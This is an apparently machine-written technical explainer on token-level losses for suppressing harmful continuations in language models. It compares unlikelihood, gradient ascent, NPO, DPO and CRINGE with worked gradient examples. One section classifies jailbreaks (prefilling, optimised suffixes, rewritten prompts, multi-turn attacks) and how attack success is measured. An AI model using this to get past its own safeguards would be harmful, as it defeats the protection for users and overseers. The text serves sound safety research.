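# Token-level contrastive losses for suppressing harmful continuations in language models

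## What does it mean to train a model away from a harmful next token?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests for help with serious harm by training it on many harmful requests followed by refusals. They can also use a token-level contrastive loss. A loss is a number that training reduces, and this one falls when the model gives less probability to particular tokens that would begin or continue a harmful answer, and more to a safe alternative. The method is appealing because it acts directly on the model's choice of next token. However, it may miss much of the harm that comes from whole answers and conversations, where no single token need look wrong.

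### Next-token prediction

At every step the model takes in its context, meaning the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists. It computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials in the softmax make every probability positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Lowering one token's probability therefore raises the combined probability of the others. A finite logit never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so training can make a harmful token very rare but cannot rule it out. The generating program picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw), adds it to the context and runs the model again.

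The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, uses the sentence "I like orange and blue cars", where the factor for "blue" is its probability given "I like orange and". For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

The probability of an exact answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so one small factor can make the whole product small. If training cuts the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.006 and nothing else changes, that exact answer becomes a hundred times less likely. However, an answer with the same content but a different opening has its own probability, which may have risen.

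Models first learn these probabilities from large amounts of ordinary text, and at that stage they only continue the text they are given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no later training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in internet gambling law. Models learn to refuse later, in post-training, the set of stages that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

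### What refusal training does to the other tokens

The standard loss for training on given answers is cross-entropy, which at each position is −log p(target), where the target is the example answer's token at that position. For a concrete case, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, shows two replies to a question that asks for reasons pregnant women should let their partners decide for them. The question contains no alarming word. Llama-3-8B's reply began "I cannot", while DeepSeek-R1-7B's began "Certainly!" and went on to list supposed benefits.

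Suppose that before any refusal training, a model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.60 as the first token of its answer, "I" 0.30, and all other tokens 0.10 in total. The training example is a refusal that starts with "I", so "I" is the target and the loss is −ln 0.30, about 1.20. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. It is p − 1 for the target and p for every other token, where p is the token's probability. The gradient is therefore −0.70 for "I", 0.60 for "Certainly", and 0.10 in total for the other tokens. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logit for "I" and lowers all the others, "Certainly" most of all.

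Cross-entropy lowers "Certainly", at first more than any other token, but only because "Certainly" is not the target token, "I". It lowers an irrelevant word such as "banana" for the same reason, but by less because the model gave it less probability to begin with. Jiang and colleagues, who studied repetitive text rather than harm, mainly criticize the loss for having no separate category for tokens one wants to suppress. The downward push on "Certainly" also weakens as "I" becomes more likely. Once "I" reaches a probability of 0.97, all other tokens share the remaining 0.03, and the push cannot exceed that.

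Ordinary refusal training has a larger gap in the contexts it covers. It trains the model to predict the next token of the refusal after the bare prompt, then after the prompt plus "I", then after the prompt plus "I cannot", and so on, but never after "Certainly! Here's". What the model would write there changes only because the same parameters serve every context. The training doesn't specify which tokens to avoid, and it includes no example of what to do once one of them has appeared.

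Token-level losses add an explicit choice of which tokens to suppress. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "negative candidates" for tokens whose probability a loss should reduce, as part of a method for reducing repetition. Similarly, a negative token is one whose probability the loss lowers in a given context. "Certainly" is a negative token after the question about pregnant women but a good one after a request for a bread recipe.

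### One signal for the answer, or one for each token

A sequence-level loss scores a whole answer at once. The best-known example is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs: here the refusing answer y⁺ is the preferred one and the complying answer y⁻ the rejected one. DPO measures how far each has moved from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. Writing P₀ for the probability under that copy:

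r(y) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

loss = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, shows that pairs count for more when the model still ranks them in the wrong order.

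Nothing in the formula mentions tokens. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so log P(y | x) is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and the gradient splits up in the same way. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, write the part that acts on the rejected answer as a common factor times

−Σₜ wₜ ∇ log p(yₜ⁻ | context)

where wₜ is a weight for token t and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. In plain DPO every wₜ is 1. Even a sequence-level loss, then, reaches the model as a sum of token gradients. It differs from a token-level loss in how it divides the signal: DPO gives every token of the complying answer the same multiplier, while a token-level loss can set a large one for "Certainly" and for the words that state the supposed benefits, and none for "a".

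Dutulescu and colleagues show that the gradient of log p with respect to the logits has a total size of 2(1 − p). This is 0.1 for a rejected token at probability 0.95 and 1.9 for one at 0.05, so when the multipliers are equal, DPO applies the largest gradients to tokens that were already unlikely.

A rejected answer is rarely bad throughout, which is the argument for weighting its tokens individually. Penalising every token also trains the model away from grammar, formatting and true statements that the preferred answer needs. *GAW-PO* reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients point the same way as the preferred answer's. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this beat plain DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks. Some of the gain from such methods comes from penalising less. In a separate comparison with a very small β, giving every rejected token the same reduced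 weight recovered much of the training's stability, but still scored 2.09 points lower than individual weights. The benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, so they don't show whether individual weights help suppress harmful output.

A sequence-level loss has the advantage that nobody has to decide which tokens are responsible for the harm. It can also penalize a token like "Here", which is harmless alone, for the harmful text that follows it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows how this works for a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from the reference model's. The sequence-level version weights each token by the total drift at its own position and every later one, while the token-level version counts only the drift at the token's own position.

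According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the effect of a token update on the model's overall behaviour also depends on the token's position, because it scales with the probability of reaching that token. If the probability of "Certainly" has fallen to 0.01, changes to anything after it have at most a hundredth as much effect. This is consistent with shallow alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens.

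Terminology varies in this area. Welleck and colleagues also have an objective they call "sequence-level" because the model itself generated the text. It puts a separate penalty on each token, so it is a token-level loss by the definitions used here.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal here means not carrying out the request, whatever the wording, because a model can apologise and then do the task anyway. Wording also varies by model family. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) tallied the first five tokens of safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts and found that LLaMA-3.1 tends to open with "I can't", Mistral with "It's important to note" and Qwen with "I'm sorry". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead classify responses by whether they deliver what the user asked for fully, partly or not at all. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, they found full compliance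 in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The standard example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process, a routine computer maintenance task that can sound harmful because of the word "kill".

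Al Hasan and Biswas measure the two failures separately, as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses and the share of toxic prompts that it answers unsafely. Across their 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the benign prompts and answered 0.30% of the toxic ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the benign prompts but answered 29.71% of the toxic ones unsafely. Airavata-7B did poorly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. A higher refusal rate after training is therefore not evidence of safety until someone checks which requests the model now refuses.

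### Jailbreaks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards and obtain output that it would normally refuse. Four kinds of attack recur in the research on token-level losses. A prefilling attack supplies the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds and appends to a request; *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) notes that such strings often work on models other than the one used in the search. A rewritten prompt keeps the intent of a request but changes its surface form (*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, 2025). A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation in which each turn appears harmless in isolation (*Generalization Limits of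 Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, 2026).

Here, a "sequence-level jailbreak" is an attack whose harm lies in the whole prompt, conversation or answer rather than in any single token. The nearest established term is "semantic" jailbreak, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) defines as a fluent prompt that still works no matter which short run of tokens is removed. That term is narrower because it covers only prompts.

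The literature also uses "token-level" and "prompt-level" to describe how an attacker constructs a prompt. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that search over individual tokens from those that work on the meaning and instructions of a readable prompt. A token-level loss acts on the model's answer, so the shared term doesn't indicate which attacks the loss will stop. For example, an optimised suffix and a readable role-play may both be designed to make the model begin its answer with "Certainly".

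### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a harmful answer, as judged by a stated test. Many papers instead report the share of requests for which at least one of several tries succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore reaches about 60% after 90 tries.

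How success is judged matters even more. In the same study, attacks that translate the request into a less common language scored 96.0% on three models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 Vicuna responses the researchers reviewed, 31 had only translated the request back into English. The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the prompts behind a published success rate above 0.80 for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not really harmful.

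The rate of unsafe responses under attack also needs to be compared with the rate without an attack. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same requests in plain and disguised form, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with disguised ones. The share fell for three of the eight models, possibly because those models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

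Even without an attack, a model can give a harmful answer, because a token that softmax leaves at a small probability will turn up if someone asks often enough. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with no attack and an ordinary sampling setting. According to the stricter judge, half of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once, although some of the output was incoherent or off topic.

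## How does each loss push a token down?

Losses that lower the probability of a negative token differ in how hard they push once the token is rare, and in which other tokens gain the probability it loses. The gradient on the logits determines both. Which tokens gain probability matters more for safety, because those tokens may begin a different harmful answer.

### From repetition to unwanted content

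Unlikelihood training began as a cure for repetition. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing its most probable next word. In these continuations 44% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Their remedy adds a penalty to cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(target) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

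The sum runs over the negative tokens c, and the constant α sets the weight of the penalty. The negative tokens were all the words already in the context except the correct next one, so they needed no labelling. Duplicates fell to 28%, then to 6% after another 1,500 updates that also penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7 (lower is better).

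Penalising random words also reduces repetition, but less than penalising repeated phrases does. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words that the model generated, duplicates on their validation text fell from 43% to 25%. Penalising the repeated phrases instead reduced duplicates to 13%. The random penalty may have worked because a word drawn at random from repetitive text is often a repeat.

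By 2019, losses of this kind were being used against unwanted content as well as dull text. Welleck and colleagues credit He and Glass with a related method, negative training, which discouraged both malicious and generic replies in dialogue models that year. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Li, Roller and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss to suppress contradictions. They took pairs of sentences that people had marked as consistent or contradictory, trained a dialogue model on the consistent replies with cross-entropy, and penalised every token of the contradictory ones. Without the penalty, contradictions had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses so many words from the sentence it contradicts. The penalty raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9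 and that of neutral replies only to 39.4.

In one example, the penalty raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running. After a speaker said they did like running, the reply's perplexity fell from 26.2 to 3.1. None of the words is bad in itself, so the model had learned to suppress them only where they were wrong. A model needs the same skill to suppress "Certainly" only after harmful requests. The effect was much weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. These tests also scored replies that the researchers supplied, so they don't show what the model would write by itself.

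### How hard each loss pushes

Take a single negative token c and any other token j. Raising c's own logit raises p(c) at the rate p(c)(1 − p(c)), and raising j's logit lowers p(c) at the rate p(c)p(j). The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p(c)), grows with p(c) at the rate 1/(1 − p(c)). Multiplying these rates gives the gradient of the loss on each logit:

on c: p(c)

on every other token j: −p(c) · p(j) / (1 − p(c))

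Training therefore lowers c's logit and raises all the others. The push on c's logit equals c's probability, so it is 0.9 when the probability is 0.9 but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. This means the loss has little effect once a token's probability is low. The loss also cannot go below zero.

Gradient ascent is a cruder method that runs ordinary training in reverse and minimises log p(c). From the gradient of log p in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the pushes are:

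on c: 1 − p(c)

on every other token j: −p(j)

With both gradient ascent and unlikelihood, the gradients over the logits sum to zero, so the other logits together gain whatever the negative token's logit loses. Gradient ascent has its strengths the wrong way round, because it pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. The gradient on the negative token's logit is only 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9, but 0.99 when it is 0.01. The unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by p(c)/(1 − p(c)), so the two are equal only when p(c) is 0.5. Starting from a probability of 0.01, subtracting the gradient from the logits once lowers the token's probability to below 0.004 with gradient ascent and only to about 0.0099 with unlikelihood. Gradient ascent never reaches a minimum, since log p(c) has no lower bound.

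This ruins models in practice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then trained it to forget some of them. When they targeted 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best forgetting at the sixth step, after which both the forgetting and the model's other abilities collapsed. Models trained this way ended up writing gibberish. Adding ordinary training on the remaining biographies did not prevent the collapse. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

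Their own method, NPO, starts from DPO and drops the preferred answer. With P for the probability of the unwanted answer and P₀ for its probability under the reference model, the loss and its gradient are:

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

gradient = W · ∇ log P, where W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

The weight W limits the push. It starts at 1, where NPO and gradient ascent coincide, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It shrinks more slowly when β is smaller. For an answer that has become 100 times less likely, W is about 0.02 if β is 1, but 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification model, gradient ascent drifts from the starting model in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO drifts in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

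Unlikelihood pushes a token down less when the token is already improbable. NPO's push weakens only as the whole answer becomes less probable than it was before training, so an answer that was improbable from the start still gets the full push.

On the harder task of forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the other biographies achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping most of the model's abilities. Giving the ordinary training more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts. That is a good outcome for forgetting, but a safety team would usually want a refusal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as convenient because nobody has to specify a replacement answer, but this also leaves open what the model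 will say.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model responding to a harmful request gives its possible first tokens the probabilities in the "Start" column below. "Sure", "Here" and "Step" would begin a complying answer, and "Sorry" would begin a refusal. For simplicity, "other" counts as a single token. Each remaining column shows the result of one step that changes every logit by exactly its gradient, with α set to 1 where both losses apply.

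| First token | Start | Unlikelihood on "Sure" | Cross-entropy on "Sorry" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 0.195 |
| Here | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| Sorry | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| Step | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| other | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

In the unlikelihood column, the gradient on "Sure" is 0.50. The factor p(c)/(1 − p(c)) is 1, so the gradients on the other tokens are −0.25, −0.15, −0.08 and −0.02. The logit for "Sure" therefore falls by 0.50 and the logit for "Here" rises by 0.25. This multiplies their probabilities by e^−0.50 and e^0.25, and the softmax then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

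The penalty lowers the probability of "Sure" by a third, as intended. But 63% of the lost probability goes to "Here", which becomes the most likely first token, and only 26% goes to "Sorry". The combined probability of the three complying openings therefore falls only from 0.83 to 0.79.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* explains the pattern. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that after a negative update each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the alternative's current probability, so the leading alternative gets the largest boost. A small change in the logits then alters a probability by approximately

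Δp(i) = p(i) · [ Δz(i) − Σⱼ p(j) Δz(j) ]

according to *F-GRPO* (2026). A likely token benefits twice: its logit rises more, and the formula multiplies that rise by a larger probability. In the example "Here" grows by 42%, "Sorry" by 28% and "other" by 13%. Freed probability goes first to tokens that were already likely, and in a model that is inclined to comply, those include other ways to comply.

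Cross-entropy on "Sorry" does better here than the penalty alone, because it lowers "Sure" slightly further and also lowers "Here". This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Both losses push "Sure" down with a force equal to its probability, but they treat the rest of the vocabulary differently. Cross-entropy also pushes down every other token except the target, each with a force equal to that token's probability.

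Using both losses doubles the push on "Sure" and cancels the pushes on "Here", "Step" and "other", whose probabilities rise slightly only because the total must stay at one. The pushes cancel exactly because "Sure" starts at 0.5. When α is 1 and the negative token's probability is above 0.5, the combined loss also raises the logits of all the irrelevant tokens, according to the formula Welleck and colleagues derive.

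The combination works better than either loss alone, but it also takes a larger step. A single cross-entropy step of twice the size would work even better, with "Sorry" at 0.66, "Sure" at 0.15 and "Here" at 0.12. So this arithmetic gives little reason to add a penalty when a good refusal token is available as a target. The penalty is more clearly useful when nobody knows which token should come instead, for example in the middle of a harmful answer.

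This describes one position in one context. Real training changes the model's parameters, which many contexts share, and optimisers rescale the steps. The example therefore shows the direction of each loss's push, but not the size of its effect in a trained model.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to use this redistribution in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*. They apply the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions to which a model assigns high probability, hoping to move that probability to solutions that might be right. They keep α small because a large value destabilises training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 20.2% over six benchmarks. Choosing better correct solutions to train on raised this to 26.2%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 25.6%. However, the penalty slightly increased the share of problems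 that the model solved at least once in many tries, from 69.0% to 69.4%.

In mathematics, the model's second choice has a fair chance of being correct, but after a harmful request, a compliant model's second choice is probably harmful too. *ExPO* (2025), which also studies reasoning, concludes more generally that pushing outputs down is ineffective by itself unless the model already gives the right output a high probability.

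The obvious repair is to penalise "Here" as well, but this works less well than one would expect. With several negative tokens, the unlikelihood loss adds up their separate penalties, and each penalty raises the logits of all tokens but its own. Jiang and colleagues show that the gradient on a negative token n becomes

p(n) · [ 1 − Σ p(m) / (1 − p(m)) ]

where the sum runs over the other negative tokens m. For "Here" this is 0.25 × (1 − 0.50/0.50), which is zero. The penalty on "Sure" pushes "Here" up exactly as hard as its own penalty pushes it down. After the step "Here" stands at 0.277, higher than before, and "Sure" has fallen only to 0.398. If "Sure" had started above 0.5, the loss would have raised the logit of a token that it was supposed to suppress. Penalising the combined probability instead, with −log(1 − p(Sure) − p(Here)), removes the problem, since each token then gets a downward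 push equal to its own probability.

Penalising an already unlikely token carries another risk, at least with gradient ascent. One step of gradient ascent on "Step", which starts at 0.08, raises "Sure" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers "Sorry" from 0.15 to 0.13. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect: probability moves from the less likely outputs to the most likely one, and the effect grows as the penalised output becomes less likely. It is one possible cause of likelihood displacement. The unlikelihood loss barely pushes "Step" down and raises "Sure" only to 0.51.

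### Losses that name an alternative

The contrastive token loss of Jiang and colleagues compares the negative tokens directly with the target:

loss = log( 1 + Σ exp( z(n) − z(target) ) )

This loss is cross-entropy computed as if the target and the negative tokens were the whole vocabulary. The gradient on each negative token's logit is that token's share of the probability within this group. The gradient on the target's logit is minus the sum of the negative tokens' gradients, and the gradient on every other logit is zero. With "Sure" as the negative token and "Sorry" as the target, the gradient on "Sure" is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. One step takes "Sure" to 0.256 and "Sorry" to 0.358. "Here" rises to 0.276 even though its logit is unchanged, because the softmax normalizes over all tokens.

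Adding "Here" as a second negative token now has the intended effect. The loss pushes both negative tokens down, with a push of 0.56 on "Sure" and 0.28 on "Here", and the step leaves "Here" at 0.206 and "Sorry" at 0.375. A negative token's share of the group is always positive, so the penalty on one cannot cancel the penalty on another. The loss also weakens once the target is much more likely than the negative tokens, which is a more useful point than where unlikelihood weakens.

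Jiang and colleagues train with this loss and ordinary cross-entropy together. On GPT-2 small, repetition by the four-item measure was 50.9% with cross-entropy alone, 33.9% with the token-level unlikelihood loss and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. Human text scored 1.1%. The comparison favours naming an alternative token, but perplexity on passages of 50 tokens rose from 26.0 to 64.0.

In ordinary text, the next word in the document is a natural target. A harmful answer has no such word, since nobody has written down what should have replaced its fifteenth token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model supply the alternative. For each token of an unwanted answer, their CRINGE loss takes the k tokens that the model considers most likely, leaving out the negative one, and draws one of them in proportion to its probability. It then contrasts the pair:

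loss = log( 1 + exp( z(negative) − z(sampled) ) )

The method also trains on good answers with ordinary cross-entropy. Adolphs and colleagues state that it assumes a model good enough to propose reasonable candidates, and the worked example shows why this assumption matters. If k is 3, the loss draws "Here" as the alternative to "Sure" 52% of the time, "Sorry" 31% and "Step" 17%. When it draws "Here", one step lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.258 and raises that of "Here" to 0.490, so their combined probability only falls from 0.750 to 0.748. With a model that already refuses most of the time, the loss would usually draw a refusal.

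CRINGE's training loop partly addresses this problem. After a first round, the model writes new answers to the training prompts, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training resumes with these answers added. If the model has merely switched from one bad opening to another, its new answers therefore provide new negative examples.

The loop made replies safer in a test by Adolphs and colleagues. They gave BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot, toxic comments from Wikipedia and had a classifier judge its replies. The classifier rated 59.4% of replies safe before training, 86.7% after unlikelihood training, 94.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after the full loop. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot's word overlap with human replies rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6. One round of CRINGE was no better than DIRECTOR, a model with a built-in classifier, which scored 95.2%. The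 same classifier labelled the training replies and judged the test, which inflates the final figure, although a separate tool also favoured CRINGE. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the chatbot was tiny by current standards and its task, answering abuse without joining in, is easier than recognising and refusing a harmful request.

A loss that names an alternative can also teach the model to use it too broadly. In the experiments with fictitious authors, models that learned to say "I don't know" in place of the unwanted facts tended to say it in reply to commonsense questions too, which is much like over-refusal.

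### DPO as a sum over tokens

DPO goes further and supplies a whole preferred answer as the alternative. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write its loss as a sum over tokens:

loss = −log σ( β Σₜ log[ p(yₜ⁺) / p₀(yₜ⁺) ] − β Σₜ log[ p(yₜ⁻) / p₀(yₜ⁻) ] )

Here p₀ is a token's probability under the reference model, and each probability depends on the context up to that point. Differentiating shows what happens to a single token of the rejected answer. The push on its logit is

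M · (1 − p(yₜ⁻)), where M = β σ( β [ r(y⁻) − r(y⁺) ] )

and r(y), as before, is the change in an answer's log probability since the start of training. The second factor is the push of gradient ascent, and the multiplier M is the brake. M begins at β/2 and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens.

All the tokens of an answer share the factor σ in M, so making one token less likely weakens the push on the rest. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training makes the first token of the rejected answer 1,000 times less likely without changing anything else. The factor then drops from 0.50 to 0.33 for every later token, even though the model is still as likely as before to continue the harmful answer once it has begun. NPO's weight W is also shared across tokens. In unlikelihood, the factor that weakens the push at each position depends only on the probability of the token there.

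The brake also responds only to the gap between the refusal and the complying answer. The loss falls if the refusal becomes more likely, but it also falls if both answers become less likely and the complying one drops faster. This second case is called likelihood displacement, and the loss does not control which outputs gain the lost probability.

Sharing one signal does not force the model to blame every token equally. Rafailov and colleagues show that after ideal training, the log ratio at each token has an exact interpretation:

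β log( p / p₀ ) = reward for this token + V(after it) − V(before it)

V is the value of a position, roughly the total reward still expected from there. Including it lets a token like "Here" get a low score for what follows it. In principle, a model could learn such scores from whole answers alone, given enough pairs. The opposing pushes on a word that appears in both preferred and rejected answers may largely cancel, while a word that appears only in harmful answers is always pushed down.

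The result describes the optimum and does not guarantee that a real training run reaches it. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked these token scores during DPO training and found that their overall ranking gradually settled, but the highest-scoring fifth of tokens early in training had limited overlap with the highest-scoring fifth at the end. *Se-DPO* therefore learns its token weights during training.

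## Which tokens of a harmful answer should be penalised?

A token-level loss needs a rule for choosing which tokens to penalise, and this choice is difficult because a harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai et al., 2024) shows two answers to someone who wants to start a pyramid scheme. The preferred answer explains that such schemes are illegal, while the rejected one starts with "Step 1" and suggests creating a website and promising investors high returns. A lawful business plan would use most of the same words. Comparing the two answers word by word doesn't help much, since a refusal and a complying answer usually differ from the first word on.

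Researchers who train models to forget particular facts also have to choose which tokens to penalise. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides each answer into unwanted words and general words, and penalises only the unwanted ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates tokens that identify the facts, such as names, dates and quantities, from structural tokens such as punctuation and function words. Practical rules estimate a weight for each token and multiply the token's loss by it. Ideally, a name would get a weight of 1 and a comma a weight of 0.

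This works better for facts than for harm. The name of a person the model should forget is unwanted in almost any answer, but "website" is harmful only as part of the pyramid scheme. A rule for harmful answers therefore has to judge each token in its context.

### Labelled text

The most direct rule is to let a classifier mark the risky text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, do this during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. Their method, SLUNG, gives each token x a label l, which is 1 for high-risk text and 0 for everything else:

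loss = Σₜ [ −(1 − lₜ) log p(xₜ) + lₜ · penalty(xₜ) ]

In the masked version the penalty is zero, so training neither teaches the model to predict high-risk tokens nor pushes it away from them. The other version uses the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), as the penalty. Both versions leave the high-risk tokens in the context, where the model still needs them to predict the harmless tokens that follow. The model should therefore learn to understand harmful text without learning to write it.

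Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pre-training, after replacing some of the documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier then scored each sentence. Even in these posts, 46% of the tokens were in sentences rated not toxic, 38% in possibly toxic sentences and only 16% in definitely toxic ones. A penalty on whole documents would therefore have fallen mostly on text that was harmless or only possibly toxic.

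The masked version ignored both the possibly and the definitely toxic sentences. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic ones, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well made the model slightly worse. If a harmless sentence is mislabelled as toxic, masking it only wastes a training example, but penalising it teaches the model to avoid harmless text. Even with the stricter cut-off, perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text was 17.91 with the penalty and 17.14 with masking (lower is better). The two versions did equally well on general text.

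To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results with an automatic tool. To measure comprehension, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from each model's internal activations. Both versions of SLUNG wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same Reddit posts in the ordinary way, and the classifier was more accurate when it used their activations. The original OLMo 1B, whose training data had been strictly filtered for toxicity, wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it.

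A second experiment used questions and answers about invented authors, whose names were the high-risk tokens. The results show how much of the effect comes from the penalty itself.

| OLMo 1B | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

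The untrained model often copied names from the question. After masked training, the model used "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject of the sentence. Most of the reduction in copied names therefore came from no longer rewarding them, and the penalty added little. This may not carry over to harmful answers, because a harmful instruction has no harmless substitute the way a name has a pronoun, and masking does not directly discourage answers that a model has already learned to give.

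Larger-scale evidence favours labelling tokens over labelling documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They masked the loss on medical tokens and, in one variant, also hid those tokens from the model. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' grasp of biology than filtering documents. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match a token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones, which eases the worry that a model must know a subject well to refuse questions about it.

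Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more medical tokens but also more harmless ones, and filtering still works given enough pre-training. A lower threshold suits an unlikelihood penalty less well, because the penalty also lowers the probability of each harmless token that the classifier catches by mistake.

Labels are fairly easy to produce once a classifier exists, but they are only as good as the definition of harm it was built on. A classifier built to detect abusive sentences will probably miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. Wang and colleagues tested toxic language and names, and left resistance to jailbreaks for future work.

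### Disagreement between two models

Liu and colleagues avoid labels by comparing two models, one that leans towards preferred answers and one that leans towards rejected answers. If the two give a token probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its weight in the DPO loss is

w = exp( μ · clamp( log(p⁺ / p⁻), −0.5, 1.5 ) )

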